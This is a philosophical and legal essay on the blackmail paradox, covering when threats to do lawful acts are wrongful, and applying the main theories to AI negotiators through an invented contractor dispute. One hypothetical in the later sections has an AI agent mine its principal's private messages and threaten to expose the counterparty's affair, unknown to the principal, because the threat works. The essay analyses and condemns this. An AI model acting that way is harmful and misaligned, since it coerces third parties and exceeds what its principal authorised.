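# Lawful threats, the blackmail paradox and AI negotiators

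## How a threat to do something lawful can be wrong

Philosophers and legal theorists use "blackmail" to mean a wrongful threat to do something that is itself permissible. In the typical case, one person knows another's secret and demands money to keep it. Revealing the secret would usually be legal, and so would asking for money, but combining the two is generally a crime. Threats to sue, complain to a regulator, call a strike or end a business relationship are mostly ordinary bargaining, but some are wrongful, and lawyers and philosophers have argued for most of a century about what separates them.

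The usual statement of the puzzle comes from the British legal scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote in a 1954 article on blackmail that two things that are "moral and legal whites" separately "make a moral and legal black" when combined (quoted in Levy 2007, *The Solution to the Real Blackmail Paradox*). Rivlin (2015), in *Blackmail, Subjectivity and Culpability*, knew of nobody who had put the problem that way before Williams.

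*What's Wrong with Blackmail?*, a column on the legal commentary site Verdict, gives a domestic example. A guest looking for the coat room walks in on the host's husband in bed with another woman. The guest may tell the host or say nothing, and may ask the husband for a favour, such as mowing the guest's lawn and shovelling the driveway for a month. But a guest who offers the husband silence in exchange for that favour has committed blackmail.

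Blackmail need not involve a secret. Levy repeats examples from the legal scholar Leo Katz, in which a person threatens to seduce someone's fiancé, or to give someone's risk-loving nineteen-year-old daughter a motorcycle for Christmas. Both acts are lawful, and either threat could be used to extract money.

### The parts of a threat

In a conditional threat, the sender says they will do something unwelcome unless the target, a person or firm, meets a demand. Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, points out that such a statement nearly always carries an offer too. "Pay me or I will tell your wife" means that the sender will tell if the target doesn't pay, and will keep quiet if the target does. So the proposal has a threatened act, a promised restraint and a demand.

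A threat can be wrong because of the act threatened, the demand, or the restraint offered in return. "Pay me or I will burn down your shop" is wrong because of the act threatened. "Shred the accounts before the auditors arrive or I will cancel our contract" may threaten something the sender is free to do, but it demands something the target must not do. A building inspector who offers to overlook a dangerous wall for $500 is promising not to do what the job requires, and Rivlin notes that such proposals come close to bribery.

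Blackmail is puzzling because it can be free of all these faults. Dominiak and Wysocki (2025), in *Libertarianism and the Paradox of Blackmail*, follow the philosopher Michael Clark in restating Williams's puzzle with three innocent parts instead of two. In this version, it is lawful to ask for money, to threaten a lawful act and to offer not to do it, but unlawful to combine them.

Threats also need to be distinguished from offers, which is difficult. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* gives the standard account, on which a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept. Both definitions need a point of comparison, which the philosopher Robert Nozick called the baseline. He saw two candidates for it, what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who beats a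 slave every morning promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick counted it as a threat because the slave would prefer the morally required course of events to the normal one.

Neither baseline clearly classes blackmail as a threat. If a gossip who would have told a man's wife his secret anyway proposes to keep quiet for money, the husband gains an option he did not have, so the proposal looks like an offer. The moral baseline does not clearly help either, because if the husband has no right to silence, disclosure leaves him no worse off than morality entitles him to be. Kiener reports that some theorists add a clause under which a proposal is also illegitimate when the proposed act, though legitimate on its own, is unduly connected to the demand, as when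 someone threatens to report another person's crimes to the police unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. The clause gives the answer most people want, but the word "unduly" leaves most of the problem unsolved. It seems better not to build a theory into the definition. A proposal can count as a threat as long as the target would rather the act did not happen and the sender makes the act depend on whether the demand is met.

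A warning differs from a threat. In *On the Immorality of Threatening*, Anderson imagines that N plans to beat M up if M does a certain thing, and that L, who has no part in the plan, tells M about it. L puts pressure on M, but may well be doing M a great favour. L reports a situation that exists anyway, whereas a person who makes a threat creates the situation. By that test, "I should warn you that I will sue" is a threat despite the word "warn", because the speaker decides whether to sue.

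The distinction holds even when the speaker is lying. If L invented N's plan, L has deceived M but perhaps committed no crime against M. A credible threat by L to attack M may be an assault even if L doesn't mean it. Anderson compares this to the difference between theft by fraud and theft by robbery, so on this view a bluff is more than a false statement about the future.

### The threat principle

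Most threats to do lawful things trouble nobody. An employee may say she will leave unless her pay goes up, or a supplier may hold back the next delivery until the customer pays the last invoice. Kiener gives this example of a legitimate threat: "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you". Gordon (1993), in *Truth and Consequences*, observes that people may ordinarily bargain over harmful acts they are free to perform. A landowner who could lawfully build a fence that blocks a neighbour's sun may accept payment not to build it.

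Berman calls the pattern behind these cases the threat principle, the presumption that a threat is permissible if, and only if, the threatened act is permissible. Because this is only a presumption, there are four possibilities, and Berman names or gives an example of each.

| | Permissible to threaten | Impermissible to threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible to do | Bargaining | Blackmail |
| Impermissible to do | Nuclear deterrence | Extortion |

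Bargaining and extortion follow the principle that a threat is wrong if and only if carrying it out would be wrong. Nuclear deterrence is an exception because it might be permissible to threaten a retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out. Blackmail is an exception in the other direction, since it is wrong to threaten an act that may be permissible. Scholars distinguish blackmail from extortion, but Levy cautions that legislatures do not, and many statutes use "extortion" for both.

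Levy gives a reason to expect the principle to hold in criminal law. Carrying out a threat is arguably more harmful than making it, so if the act is not bad enough to be a crime, the threat should not be one either.

Gordon rejects the assumption that threatening an act is a lesser form of doing it. A blackmailer makes the threat to the person with the secret but would make the disclosure to other people, and the threat induces its recipient to act in a way that disclosure does not. The blackmailer is also selling silence, and the law often forbids people to sell what it leaves them free to do. A citizen, for example, may vote for anyone but may not take money for the vote. American constitutional law similarly restricts governments, which may be free to withhold a benefit but not to offer it on condition that the recipient gives up a constitutional right.

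Gordon's differences show how a threat to do something lawful can be wrong, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks the threat principle must be true. They don't help much in sorting wrongful threats from acceptable ones, because they are also present in plenty of bargaining that nobody wants to forbid. The employee who wants a raise, for example, is inducing someone to act and charging for something she could have done for nothing.

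Anderson doubts the other half of the principle, which condemns threats to do wrong. Picking someone's pocket and beating someone up are both wrong, but a thief who announces a plan to take a wallet mostly helps the owner guard it, while a credible threat of a beating can be a serious wrong in itself. If a threat were wrong simply because the threatened act is wrong, the two announcements should be closer morally than they are. Anderson accepts that wrongful acts and wrongful threats often go together, and denies only that the first explains the second. On this reading, the principle is a fair guide to which threats deserve suspicion, but it does not explain why any of them is wrong.

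### Legal and moral blackmail

Permissible by what standard? Plenty of conduct is lawful and still wrong, so Berman divides the subject in two. Legal blackmail is an unlawful threat to do what is lawful. Moral blackmail is a morally wrong threat to do what is morally permissible. (Legal blackmail is therefore not blackmail that the law allows.)

Two pairs of cases show the difference. In the first, a gay man with a religious and socially conservative upbringing has come out to only a few close friends. An acquaintance sees him leaving a gay bar in another town, and either tells the man's friends and coworkers or demands $10,000 to keep quiet. In the second, an acquaintance learns that a husband is cheating on his wife, who seems not to know, and either tells the wife or demands $10,000 from the husband for silence.

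Berman thinks existing law is best described as allowing both disclosures and criminalizing both threats. He thinks the moral view that best fits widespread opinion is that both threats are wrong, and so is outing the man, but telling the wife is permissible. The threat to out the man is therefore legal blackmail but moral extortion, because the threatened act is itself morally wrong. The threat to tell the wife is blackmail in both senses. Berman invites readers who judge the disclosures differently to substitute other cases.

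The outing case raises only the legal question of why the law punishes the threat but not the disclosure. Freedom of speech may be part of the answer. Levy sets out the argument that free speech protects disclosure, because disclosure is communication, but does not protect someone who wants to profit from silence. But Levy adds that many activities are lawful without a free-speech defence, so the argument explains why disclosure is legal but not why the threat is a crime.

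The adultery case adds a harder, moral question, which is why it is wrong to threaten to tell the wife if there is nothing wrong with telling her. Berman thinks even lawyers should be wary of a theory that cannot answer this, since whatever solves the moral puzzle may also solve the legal one. Berman's own solution depends on the sender's motives. Rivlin defends a more drastic solution, which denies that such cases exist. On this view, whenever blackmail is wrong, the threatened act turns out to be impermissible itself, as in the outing case.

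### Whether it is a paradox

Much of the literature speaks of "the paradox of blackmail", but several writers object to the name. Gordon argues that it is not a paradox in the strict sense, which is a statement that leads to a contradiction whether it is true or false. Suppose a judge declares that blackmail is unlawful and that people may always demand money by threatening to do something they have a right to do. If the declaration is true, there is a contradiction, because blackmail is both unlawful and lawful. If the second half is false, there is no contradiction, because it just means that people may do some things they may not threaten to do.

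It is not unusual for lawful acts to become unlawful when combined. The Verdict column points out that an adult may sleep with any consenting adult and may ask anyone for money, but most American states forbid making one a condition of the other. Similarly, people may give away a kidney but not sell it.

Levy agrees that a surprising combination is merely odd, but sees the real paradox as a conflict between the strong intuition that blackmail should be a crime and six seemingly good arguments that it should be legal. The first argument is the threat principle, here the claim that if an act is lawful, so is threatening to do it. Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, similarly describes a conflict between popular intuition and reasoned reflection. The libertarians Murray Rothbard and Walter Block, whom Dominiak and Wysocki criticize, side with the arguments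 and would make blackmail legal.

Gordon seems right about the logic, but anyone who accepts the employee's threat to leave and condemns the guest's threat to tell still has to explain the difference, whether or not the problem is a paradox.

### The contractor case

The same problem arises with AI negotiators, which are AI agents that bargain or press claims for someone else. The person or organization an AI negotiator acts for is its principal, and the party on the other side, who would be the target of any threat, is the counterparty. Because an AI negotiator speaks for its principal, its message that the principal will sue is a threat, unlike L's message to M, which was a warning about what an unconnected person intended to do.

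In an invented dispute, a homeowner hired a contractor whose work was defective. She wants $2,400 from him for it and has asked an AI agent to get the money. The agent could send any one of five messages.

- Message A tells the contractor to pay $2,400 or the homeowner will sue him over the work.
- Message B tells him to pay $2,400 or the licensing board will receive a report about the same defective work.
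- Message C tells him to pay $2,400 or the tax authority will receive a report that he owes unpaid tax. The tax has nothing to do with the homeowner's job. The agent found out about it from old messages.
- Message D tells him to pay $10,000 or his wife will learn that he is having an affair.
- Message E repeats message A word for word, but the homeowner has told the agent that she will never sue.

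In these examples, the defects, the unpaid tax and the affair are all real, and the law would permit each threatened act if it came without a demand. In the first three messages, the sum demanded is the same and only the consequence of refusing differs. In message D, the sum differs too. The contractor cannot tell message E from message A, because they differ only in something the homeowner has said to her agent.

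## The sender's motive

One way to judge the messages in the contractor case is by the sender's reasons for suing, reporting or telling. Berman tries to solve the blackmail puzzle this way, with the adultery case as the main example. The idea first appeared in Berman (1998), *The Evidentiary Theory of Blackmail*, and Berman's 2011 chapter revises it.

### The evidentiary theory

The argument starts from the claims that disclosing the affair harms the husband and that it is wrong to harm someone knowingly without a good reason. An acquaintance who will keep quiet for $10,000 probably has no good reason, because someone who thought the wife ought to know would be unlikely to take money to keep it from her. So it would probably be wrong for this acquaintance to tell her. And getting money from people by threatening to wrong them is coercion, even if the threatened act is not a crime.

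The theory is "evidentiary" because it treats the demand for money as evidence of the state of mind in which the sender would carry out the threat, not as what makes the threat wrong. Philosophers distinguish an act-type, such as telling a wife about an affair, from an act-token, which is one person doing so on one occasion. Berman thinks the blackmail puzzle depends on confusing the two. The type is permissible in the sense that many people could do it without acting wrongly, but the token that a blackmailer threatens is probably wrong. On this view the threat principle still holds, since the threat is wrong because the threatened act is.

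The two versions of the theory differ over what counts as having a good reason. In the 1998 version, as Berman restates it, someone who knowingly causes harm is blameworthy unless they believe that the moral reasons for the act outweigh or otherwise defeat the reasons against it, and are moved at least partly by those reasons. The 2011 version drops the requirement about motive. The person need only have thought about the matter with proper care and reasonably believe that the balance of moral reasons permits the act.

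A neighbour who rightly concludes that the wife ought to know, but tells her out of spite towards the husband, is blameworthy under the 1998 version but has not wronged the husband under the 2011 version. Berman made the change because coercion seems to require a threat to wrong somebody, and it is doubtful that people wrong anyone by doing what they know they ought to do from a bad motive. He still thinks the older version solves the puzzle and warns against drawing the contrast too sharply. The choice of version makes no difference for most blackmailers, since people who don't believe they are justified nearly always have bad motives too.

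The step from the demand to the sender's state of mind needs more support than the outline gives it. Berman builds on the philosopher Michael Gorr's argument that the acquaintance must be doing wrong one way or the other. Anyone who considers exposing an affair can see a reason not to, and so has a duty to think seriously about it. An acquaintance who concludes that telling would be wrong is threatening to do wrong, and one who concludes that keeping quiet would be wrong is offering to do wrong for money. A blackmailer who believes telling would be wrong still threatens a wrong even with no intention of telling, just as a robber with an unloaded gun still makes a coercive threat.

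That leaves the question of why blackmail seems to wrong the husband in particular. To decide that the wife ought to know, the acquaintance would have to weigh the likely effects on her, the husband and any children, and what the spouses owe each other. Berman thinks people rarely think this through unless they mean to act on the answer, and someone who will keep quiet for a fee evidently doesn't. Concluding that one should keep quiet takes less thought, because the harm to the husband is more obvious and most people treat doing nothing as the default. The price is also evidence of what the acquaintance believes, because nobody would expect to get $10,000 for silence without believing that disclosure would hurt the husband badly.

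The clue can mislead. In one of Berman's examples, a close friend of the wife needs money for a child's emergency operation and, after much soul-searching, tries to blackmail the husband. He refuses, and the friend tells the wife, partly relieved to be doing what had seemed right all along. That disclosure is not wrong. Another blackmailer might sincerely think that the husband deserves to suffer, and that paying a large sum would be as fitting a punishment as exposure. Berman grants that such a threat could be permissible but doubts that it often is. Someone who profits from the punishment is unlikely to limit it to what the husband deserves, and would also have to explain what entitles them to punish him.

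So the theory gives a probability that a given threat is wrong, which is awkward for criminal law. Lamond (1996), in *Coercion, Threats, and the Puzzle of Blackmail*, traces the whole puzzle to this awkwardness, since the law rarely looks at people's motives and the puzzling cases depend on them. A statute against "wrongful disclosure" would be hard to draft and harder to enforce, so Berman suggests that legislators could instead make it a crime to disclose a secret after demanding money to keep it. The demand would serve as a rough proxy for the bad state of mind. The threatened act would then be unlawful too, and the legal puzzle would disappear.

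### Crimes, celebrity photographs and fences

Outside the adultery case, the clue sometimes points to something else, or to nothing. If a witness demands money for not reporting a crime, the report itself would be fine, so Berman looks for the wrong in the offer of silence. People tend to forgive a witness who says nothing, because silence often comes from loyalty to the culprit, fear of retaliation or distrust of the police. Asking for money rules out these sympathetic explanations. The proposal is therefore wrong, and worse than merely failing to report, but it is not coercive, because the wrong lies in the offered silence and not in the threatened report.

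Berman thinks the question is hard if the witness is also the victim and wants only fair compensation for the crime. There is still something wrong with offering not to report a criminal, but compensating the victim may be a good enough reason to justify it. The answer depends on how much the public needs this offender prosecuted, and on how likely the victim is to get compensation or see the offender punished by going to the police.

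Next, suppose someone has an embarrassing photograph of a celebrity, for which a tabloid will pay $1,000, and offers it to the celebrity at the same price. Berman thinks whether the offer is permissible depends on why one believes it would be all right to sell to the tabloid, if one does. If the reason is that celebrities have accepted this kind of exposure, so that there is no serious moral reason against the sale, the offer reveals nothing that matters and is permissible. If the sale is permissible only because the public has a strong interest in seeing the picture, the offer to suppress it is some evidence that the seller doesn't believe in that interest, and better evidence that the seller isn't acting on it. Either way, Berman would not criminalize the offer while selling to the tabloid remains lawful, because the offer gives the celebrity a right of first refusal. But the state could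 cap a price far above the tabloid's, as it caps the prices of other monopolists.

The content of a demand can also count in the sender's favour. Berman imagines a threat to out a closeted congressman unless he stops supporting anti-gay legislation. The best reason for outing him is to expose his hypocrisy, and that reason weakens or disappears if he changes his position. The demand is therefore consistent with the sender having a good reason for disclosure. A threat to out a rich miser unless he gives $1 million to Alzheimer's research is different. The cause is admirable, but the demand has nothing to do with whether outing him would be right. One explanation of why a connection between threat and demand seems to matter, then, is that it is evidence of the sender's motive.

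Threats that involve no secret work the same way. A landowner tells her neighbour that she will put up an ugly structure on her own land unless he pays her not to. If she wants the structure, she is generally allowed to put her interests ahead of his. If she wants it only as a way to get paid, Berman calls it a "spite structure", and building it would be wrong because there is a moral reason against it and none for it. The neighbour usually can't tell which it is. If she proposes a wind turbine and asks for the energy savings she would forgo, her motive looks honest. An outdoor sculpture is more suspicious, though her motive may be honest there too. By contrast, a seller who asks an outrageous price for a baseball signed by Babe Ruth threatens only to keep the ball, which is not wrong, so the threat is not coercive even if the price is exploitative.

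These results are mostly plausible, and "it depends" is a suitable answer in the fence case, where neighbours do argue about whether the sender means it. But the results rely heavily on prior judgments about which disclosures need a justification, so people who disagree about those judgments will get different answers from the same theory.

### Retaliation, disregard and intended harm

Other writers agree that the sender's reasons matter but disagree about how. Katz (1993) argues in *Blackmail and Other Forms of Arm-Twisting* that telling the wife out of friendship would be perfectly moral. A blackmailer who told her, however, would be retaliating against her husband for refusing to pay, which Katz calls "swinishness", a real but minor immorality.

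But if the threatened act is only a minor wrong, and the husband would rather pay than suffer it, how can taking his money be a serious wrong? Katz answers with a story about two burglars who each want the family jewellery in a man's safe. The jewellery is cheap, but the man loves it so much that he would rather take a savage beating than lose it. One burglar beats him and leaves with nothing, while the other finds the combination and takes the jewellery. Most of the colleagues Katz asked thought the second burglar should get the heavier sentence. Katz thinks they were wrong, because victims care only about how much they suffer, whereas a judge must also consider what kind of wrong the offender committed, and a beating is a worse kind than a theft.

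In blackmail, likewise, the husband's preference for paying doesn't make the taking less serious. Once the threat is immoral enough to invalidate his consent, Katz grades the offence by what the blackmailer takes or tries to take, which makes a blackmailer nearly as bad as a robber. Threatening to be surly to a museum director is not immoral enough to be blackmail, even if the director is sensitive enough to pay $10,000 to avoid it.

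Katz's account of why blackmail is serious is more convincing than the account of why the threatened act is wrong. Anyone who carries out a threat after a refusal is in some sense retaliating, including the employee who leaves because she didn't get her raise. But she presumably has a reason to leave besides the refusal, such as a better-paid job. So "retaliation" has to mean acting only because of the refusal, and we then need something like Berman's evidence to identify it.

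In the philosopher James Shaw's theory, as Rivlin describes it in *Blackmail, Subjectivity and Culpability*, the blackmailer threatens to act with "impermissible disregard" for the target's interests. The disregard disappears if the sender has independent ends that the act would serve, because those ends offset the harm. For Shaw, whether such reasons exist matters more than whether they motivate the sender. Rivlin objects by asking why the money a sender could make by selling silence does not count among the ends that offset the harm.

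One reply appeals to timing, which Rivlin thinks Berman neglects. A sender would carry out a threat only after the target refuses, when there is no longer any prospect of payment. The money was only a reason to threaten, so a blackmailer usually has no reason left to tell anyone, apart from revenge or a reputation for keeping their word. An employee with a better offer, or a creditor with a good claim, still has a reason to act after the target says no. Whether the sender would still have a reason to act after a refusal is perhaps the most useful test to come out of this group of theories, although reputation complicates it for anyone who makes many threats.

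Rivlin's own version is based on intended harm. The blackmailer threatens disclosure because it would be harmful, in order to frighten the target into paying. Rivlin argues that we should therefore judge the threatened act by the sender's reasons when making the threat. Intention affects whether the act is permissible only when the other reasons for and against it are closely balanced. Rivlin tests this on a journalist who already plans to publish a man's secret, realizes that it will hurt him, and offers to drop the story if he pays for the lost time. The harm looks like a side effect of the journalist's existing plan, but by saying "if you do not, I will publish", the journalist still uses it to give the man a reason to pay. Rivlin concludes that some of these cases are blackmail and others are legitimate bargains, depending on the facts.

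### Two challenges

Russell Christopher, a legal scholar, argued in 2006 that nobody can consistently punish blackmail. His argument uses "meta-blackmail", a threat to make a blackmail threat, such as "pay me, or I will threaten to tell your wife unless you pay me." Christopher found compelling but conflicting reasons to punish meta-blackmail more than ordinary blackmail, equally, or less. It might deserve more punishment because the sender threatens to do something illegal, whereas an ordinary blackmailer threatens something legal. It might deserve the same punishment because the two threats have the same purpose and effect, or less because the disclosure is a step further away. If blackmail were legal, meta-blackmail would be legal too, and the conflict would not arise.

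Berman (2006), in *Meta-Blackmail and the Evidentiary Theory*, denied that there is such a trilemma, and the 2011 chapter gives a pair of examples. If the sender would make the second threat immediately, the extra step hardly matters and the two offences deserve the same punishment. If instead the ordinary blackmailer threatens to disclose in ten years, and the meta-blackmailer threatens to wait ten years before making that threat, the meta-blackmailer's harm is twenty years away rather than ten, and a lighter punishment makes sense. No pair of threats is both practically equivalent and importantly different, so these two intuitions never conflict. The third intuition is that threatening a crime is worse. People think this because they assume that crimes are more serious than lawful acts, which is not true in these examples.

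The reply succeeds, but defenders of almost any theory of blackmail could use it, so it does little to support the evidentiary theory in particular. Westen's challenge is more fundamental because he disputes the role of motive itself.

In *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, Westen first sets aside the many cases in which the threatened act is itself unlawful, though not necessarily criminal. That leaves cases such as a threat to reveal that a celebrity has an illegitimate child. Westen thinks people condemn these because of an intuition that also underlies the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a good, but wrong to cause the same harm as one's aim or as a means. For example, a pilot may bomb an arms factory knowing that nearby civilians will die, but may not bomb the civilians to break the enemy's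 morale. The intuition is that someone whose purpose is to inflict a harm is culpable even if they reasonably believe it is the lesser evil. Westen thinks purpose and motive have valid roles in law and morals, but that this is a misuse of them.

Many philosophers share the worry. Rivlin cites Frances Kamm's view that if an act's good consequences justify foreseen harm to a few people, the act is permissible even for someone who does it only to harm them. On this view, a nasty motive reflects badly on the person but doesn't change whether the act is permissible. If that is right, the spiteful neighbour who tells a wife what she ought to know does nothing impermissible, and it is hard to see what is wrong with threatening to tell her.

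Berman already concedes this in the 2011 version of his theory, where someone who reasonably believes that disclosure is the lesser evil does not wrong the target by disclosing, whatever their purpose. He can still condemn harming people without having reached such a belief, and Westen's objection about purpose does not obviously apply to that. Rivlin responds differently, arguing that harmful intentions can matter to whether blackmail should be a crime even if they never make an act impermissible. A sender who would be culpable in carrying out the threat can coerce the target by making it, and may not rely on the resulting consent.

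Gordon defends the idea that Westen attacks. The defence concerns a "central case", in which the blackmailer acquires the information only to get money from the target and would not otherwise want to publish it. In that case, Gordon argues, one person deliberately sets out to harm another for gain, with no conceivable justification. The harm that matters most is the loss of the money, and the lawfulness of disclosure is a distraction, since the blackmailer chooses the threat as a tool for getting the money. Any good that might result, such as the target's wife learning the truth, is at most a side effect and cannot redeem the act. Gordon cites Thomas Nagel's observation that people who are deliberately harmed resent the ill intent as well as the harm.

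Berman and Rivlin both think that Gordon looks at the wrong act. Berman objects that what matters is the sender's state of mind in disclosing, not the reason for making the threat. The objection has force, because every hard bargainer wants the other side's money. The employee uses the prospect of leaving to get higher pay from her employer. Gordon can exclude her from the central case only because she has a reason to leave apart from the threat. Gordon's account seems accurate for the worst blackmailers, but it helps less with threats from people who have a real grievance, such as the homeowner.

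### The contractor's messages

Suppose first that the homeowner writes the messages herself. Message A, the threat to sue over the work, is an easy case. Berman explicitly says that someone who believes in good faith that they have a claim may threaten to sue, and may also offer to drop the claim because it is theirs to drop. Nothing about the proposal suggests a bad motive. It also passes the timing test, since the homeowner will still want her $2,400 if the contractor refuses.

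Message D, the threat to tell the contractor's wife about his affair, is the adultery case with a different sender. The homeowner has no apparent reason to tell the wife except that the contractor hasn't paid. Her demand for $10,000, more than four times what she wants for the defects, makes it even harder to believe that she has considered the wife's interests. Berman, Katz and Rivlin would all condemn the threat. Gordon would too, at least if the homeowner had gone looking for the secret in order to use it.

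The theories give less guidance on message B, the threat to report the defective work to the licensing board. A complaint could protect other customers, so the homeowner has a good reason to make one, and her offer to drop it for money raises the same doubts as a witness's offer not to report a crime. But she is also the victim, and wants only what she thinks the contractor owes her. Berman's reasoning about victims of crime suggests that this might justify the offer, if the defects are minor and the board would probably do little. If the contractor's work is dangerous, she shouldn't offer to stay silent for money at all. The comparison with the congressman also helps somewhat. Paying for the repairs would remove part of the reason to complain, so her demand fits the hypothesis that she cares about the bad work.

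It fits much less well in message C, because paying the homeowner does nothing about the unpaid tax. The theorists disagree about who is wronged. If the unpaid tax is an offence, then on Berman's approach to crime reports the wrong is offering to hide it, and the victim is the public. Katz thinks that reporting someone to the tax authority to settle a score is itself quite immoral, which makes the contractor a victim too. The 1998 version of the evidentiary theory is consistent with Katz's view, since the homeowner's motive for reporting would be the contractor's refusal to pay. The 2011 version is harder to reconcile with it, because the homeowner could reasonably believe that reporting a tax debt is permissible. The older version better explains why many people would feel that message C wrongs the contractor.

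### When an AI agent writes the threat

Berman's chapter does not discuss AI agents, so applying it to an AI negotiator means extending it. The theory concerns the mind of whoever would carry out the threatened act. In the contractor case this is the homeowner, since she decides whether anyone sues, complains or tells. But a message is evidence about the mind of whoever chose it. A demand for hush money is good evidence of how the homeowner would act if she chose to make it herself, but if the agent chose it, it may not be evidence about her at all, and she might not even know of it.

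Suppose the homeowner hates the contractor and hopes to see him lose his licence, but the agent she tells to send message B has no attitude towards him. Whether the threat is acceptable can't depend only on the agent's attitude, or people could make any malicious threat acceptable by having software deliver it. Her motive counts, because the report would be hers. Under the 1998 version, her spite makes the report blameworthy unless concern for other customers also moves her. Under the 2011 version, her spite doesn't make it blameworthy, provided she has considered the matter and reasonably believes that reporting him is justified. She would then have to explain why she is willing to disregard the other customers in exchange for $2,400.

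Suppose the homeowner bears the contractor no ill will and tells her agent only to recover the money. The agent searches her old messages, finds out about the contractor's affair, and threatens to tell his wife because it predicts that this threat is the most likely to work. The homeowner would never tell the wife and would be appalled to learn of the message. The contractor is still in the same position as any other target of blackmail. But if such threats were wrong only when the principal had a bad motive, this one would not be wrong.

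The agent's own motive, if it has one, doesn't distinguish a wrongful threat from an acceptable one. The agent picked the threat for its power to hurt, much as Gordon's blackmailer does, and that is a purpose in a weak sense, whether or not the agent has feelings or wishes. But an agent might pick message A for the same reason, and message A is acceptable. Choosing a threat because it works is still a bad sign for how the agent will behave in other disputes.

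The 2011 version gives a better answer, and it doesn't depend on whether an AI agent has motives. It requires anyone who knowingly causes a harm to have first formed a reasonable belief that the harm is justified. Nobody has done so here, because the homeowner doesn't know about the threat and the agent considered only the chance of payment. The homeowner's unwillingness to carry out the threat doesn't excuse it, just as an unloaded gun doesn't excuse a robber. The threat is wrong because nobody has found a justification for the harm it threatens to the contractor. An agent that did weigh the wife's interests and concluded that she ought to know would face the same difficulty as a human blackmailer, since it would be offering to act against its own conclusion for money.

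Whether the homeowner is to blame is a separate question, as is her legal responsibility. She has a good excuse if she had no reason to expect such a message, but she loses it if she finds out about it and keeps the money. If she told the agent to use whatever worked, she had little excuse to begin with.

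## Whose leverage the sender is using

In his 1984 article *Unraveling the Paradox of Blackmail*, the legal scholar James Lindgren proposed a way to judge threats without knowing the sender's state of mind. He argued that a blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to someone else and keeps the payment. Leverage is whatever makes the target prefer meeting the demand to facing the threatened act.

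### Other people's bargaining chips

When an acquaintance threatens to expose a husband's affair, the husband fears what his wife will do and what his friends will think. In a passage Katz quotes, Lindgren describes these reactions as a kind of punishment, even if the husband suffers only from knowing that people have lost respect for him. Someone who threatens to report a crime similarly relies on the state, since the criminal pays to escape prosecution, and Lindgren calls this "bargaining with the state's chip".

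This kind of blackmail involves three parties. The blackmailer takes money to settle a matter between the target and someone else, without having a direct enough interest in it. In the adultery case, as Gordon summarizes the theory, the wife gets neither the information nor any compensation. The theory also covers some threats that involve no secret. A union leader who threatens a strike to get the members higher wages is using their bargaining power for them, while one who demands a personal payment for not calling a strike is selling that power and keeping the money.

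Lindgren's theory permits most threats to sue because the claim belongs to the person making the threat. A customer with a claim for bad work, for example, can pursue it, drop it or settle it. The contractor may also worry about what other people will think if the case goes to trial, but the customer is not meddling in someone else's dispute.

Robinson, Cahill and Bartels, in *Competing Theories of Blackmail*, describe two qualifications that Lindgren makes. There is no blackmail if the sender demands exactly what the owner of the leverage would demand. Even if the demand is a little different, Lindgren doubts that anyone would call it blackmail when the sender is trying in good faith to benefit the owner. This might cover a wife's friend who tells the husband to end his affair or be exposed.

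The exception for good faith matters to anyone who bargains for someone else. Neither an AI negotiator nor a human lawyer has a stake of their own in the contractor's work, but both can use a client's leverage for the client's benefit. This doesn't entitle them to use the wife's leverage, or the state's, for the client.

Who owns the leverage can depend on the law. When the Michigan case *Briggs v. Withey* was decided in 1871, adultery was a felony, but only the injured husband or wife could initiate a prosecution. The court observed that this gave the spouse a control that victims of other felonies lacked. The leverage from a possible prosecution, which would normally belong to the state, therefore belonged partly to the spouse.

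Casebriefs' *State v. Harrington* summarizes a case that mixed the two kinds of leverage. Harrington, acting for a wife, wrote to her husband and gave him a deadline to respond if he wanted to avoid a nasty divorce. Harrington argued that the letter threatened only embarrassing divorce proceedings if the couple could not negotiate a settlement. The court upheld his conviction for blackmail under a statute covering malicious threats to accuse someone of a crime. In Lindgren's terms, the wife could bargain with her own claim to a divorce, but the power to punish her husband for adultery belonged to the state.

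### Duties to tell and duties to keep quiet

According to Robinson and colleagues, the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), sets the threat aside and asks whether the sender has a duty to disclose the information or a duty not to. A sender with a duty to disclose breaches it by keeping quiet for money, while one with a duty not to disclose is threatening to breach it. If the sender has neither duty, Feinberg thinks the law should not punish the threat.

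Katz compares Feinberg's two kinds of blackmailer to a robber and an accomplice. Someone who threatens to reveal a man's homosexuality is like a robber, because he is charging the man for secrecy the man already has a moral right to. Someone who offers not to tell the police who has been sending arson threats to a new neighbour is like an accomplice, because he is selling help with a crime.

The test depends on which duties count. Feinberg admits it is hard to say what kind of duty people have to report crimes, because the law often doesn't enforce one. He relies on a "civic duty" to cooperate with law enforcement. For duties of silence, he relies on the civil law of privacy, and he argues that people should also be able to sue over some statements that are damaging but true. Robinson and colleagues conclude that a duty counts only if the law imposes it or could legitimately do so, which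 means some moral obligations don't count.

This restriction settles the adultery case for Feinberg. He thinks that even if telling the wife were the right thing to do, no law requiring or forbidding it would be justified, so threatening to tell her should be legal. He accuses those who disagree of inconsistency, because most of them would not make it a crime either to tell a betrayed wife or to stay silent, yet they would punish an acquaintance for threatening to tell her. Feinberg still regards the blackmailer's gain as unjust, and he calls his own conclusion radical.

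Katz objects that Feinberg leaves out what many people consider the standard case of blackmail. The omission matters because the charge of inconsistency is unsound. Lawmakers can leave a choice open, as they do with voting, because they want people to make it for reasons other than money. It is coherent to think that silence about adultery is such a choice, though that is debatable.

The duty to report crimes raises a different problem because some criminal laws are unjust. *Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* (2017) discusses Allen, who blackmailed Oscar Wilde over his sexual behaviour. Sex between men was a crime in Britain at the time, so a follower of Feinberg might say that Allen had a duty to go to the police. But it would be strange to think that Allen's offence was depriving the police of a chance to arrest Wilde. Feinberg could reply that there is no duty to report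 what the law has no right to punish. In that case, the threat to Wilde was wrong because Allen had a duty to keep quiet.

### Whether the chips belong to anyone

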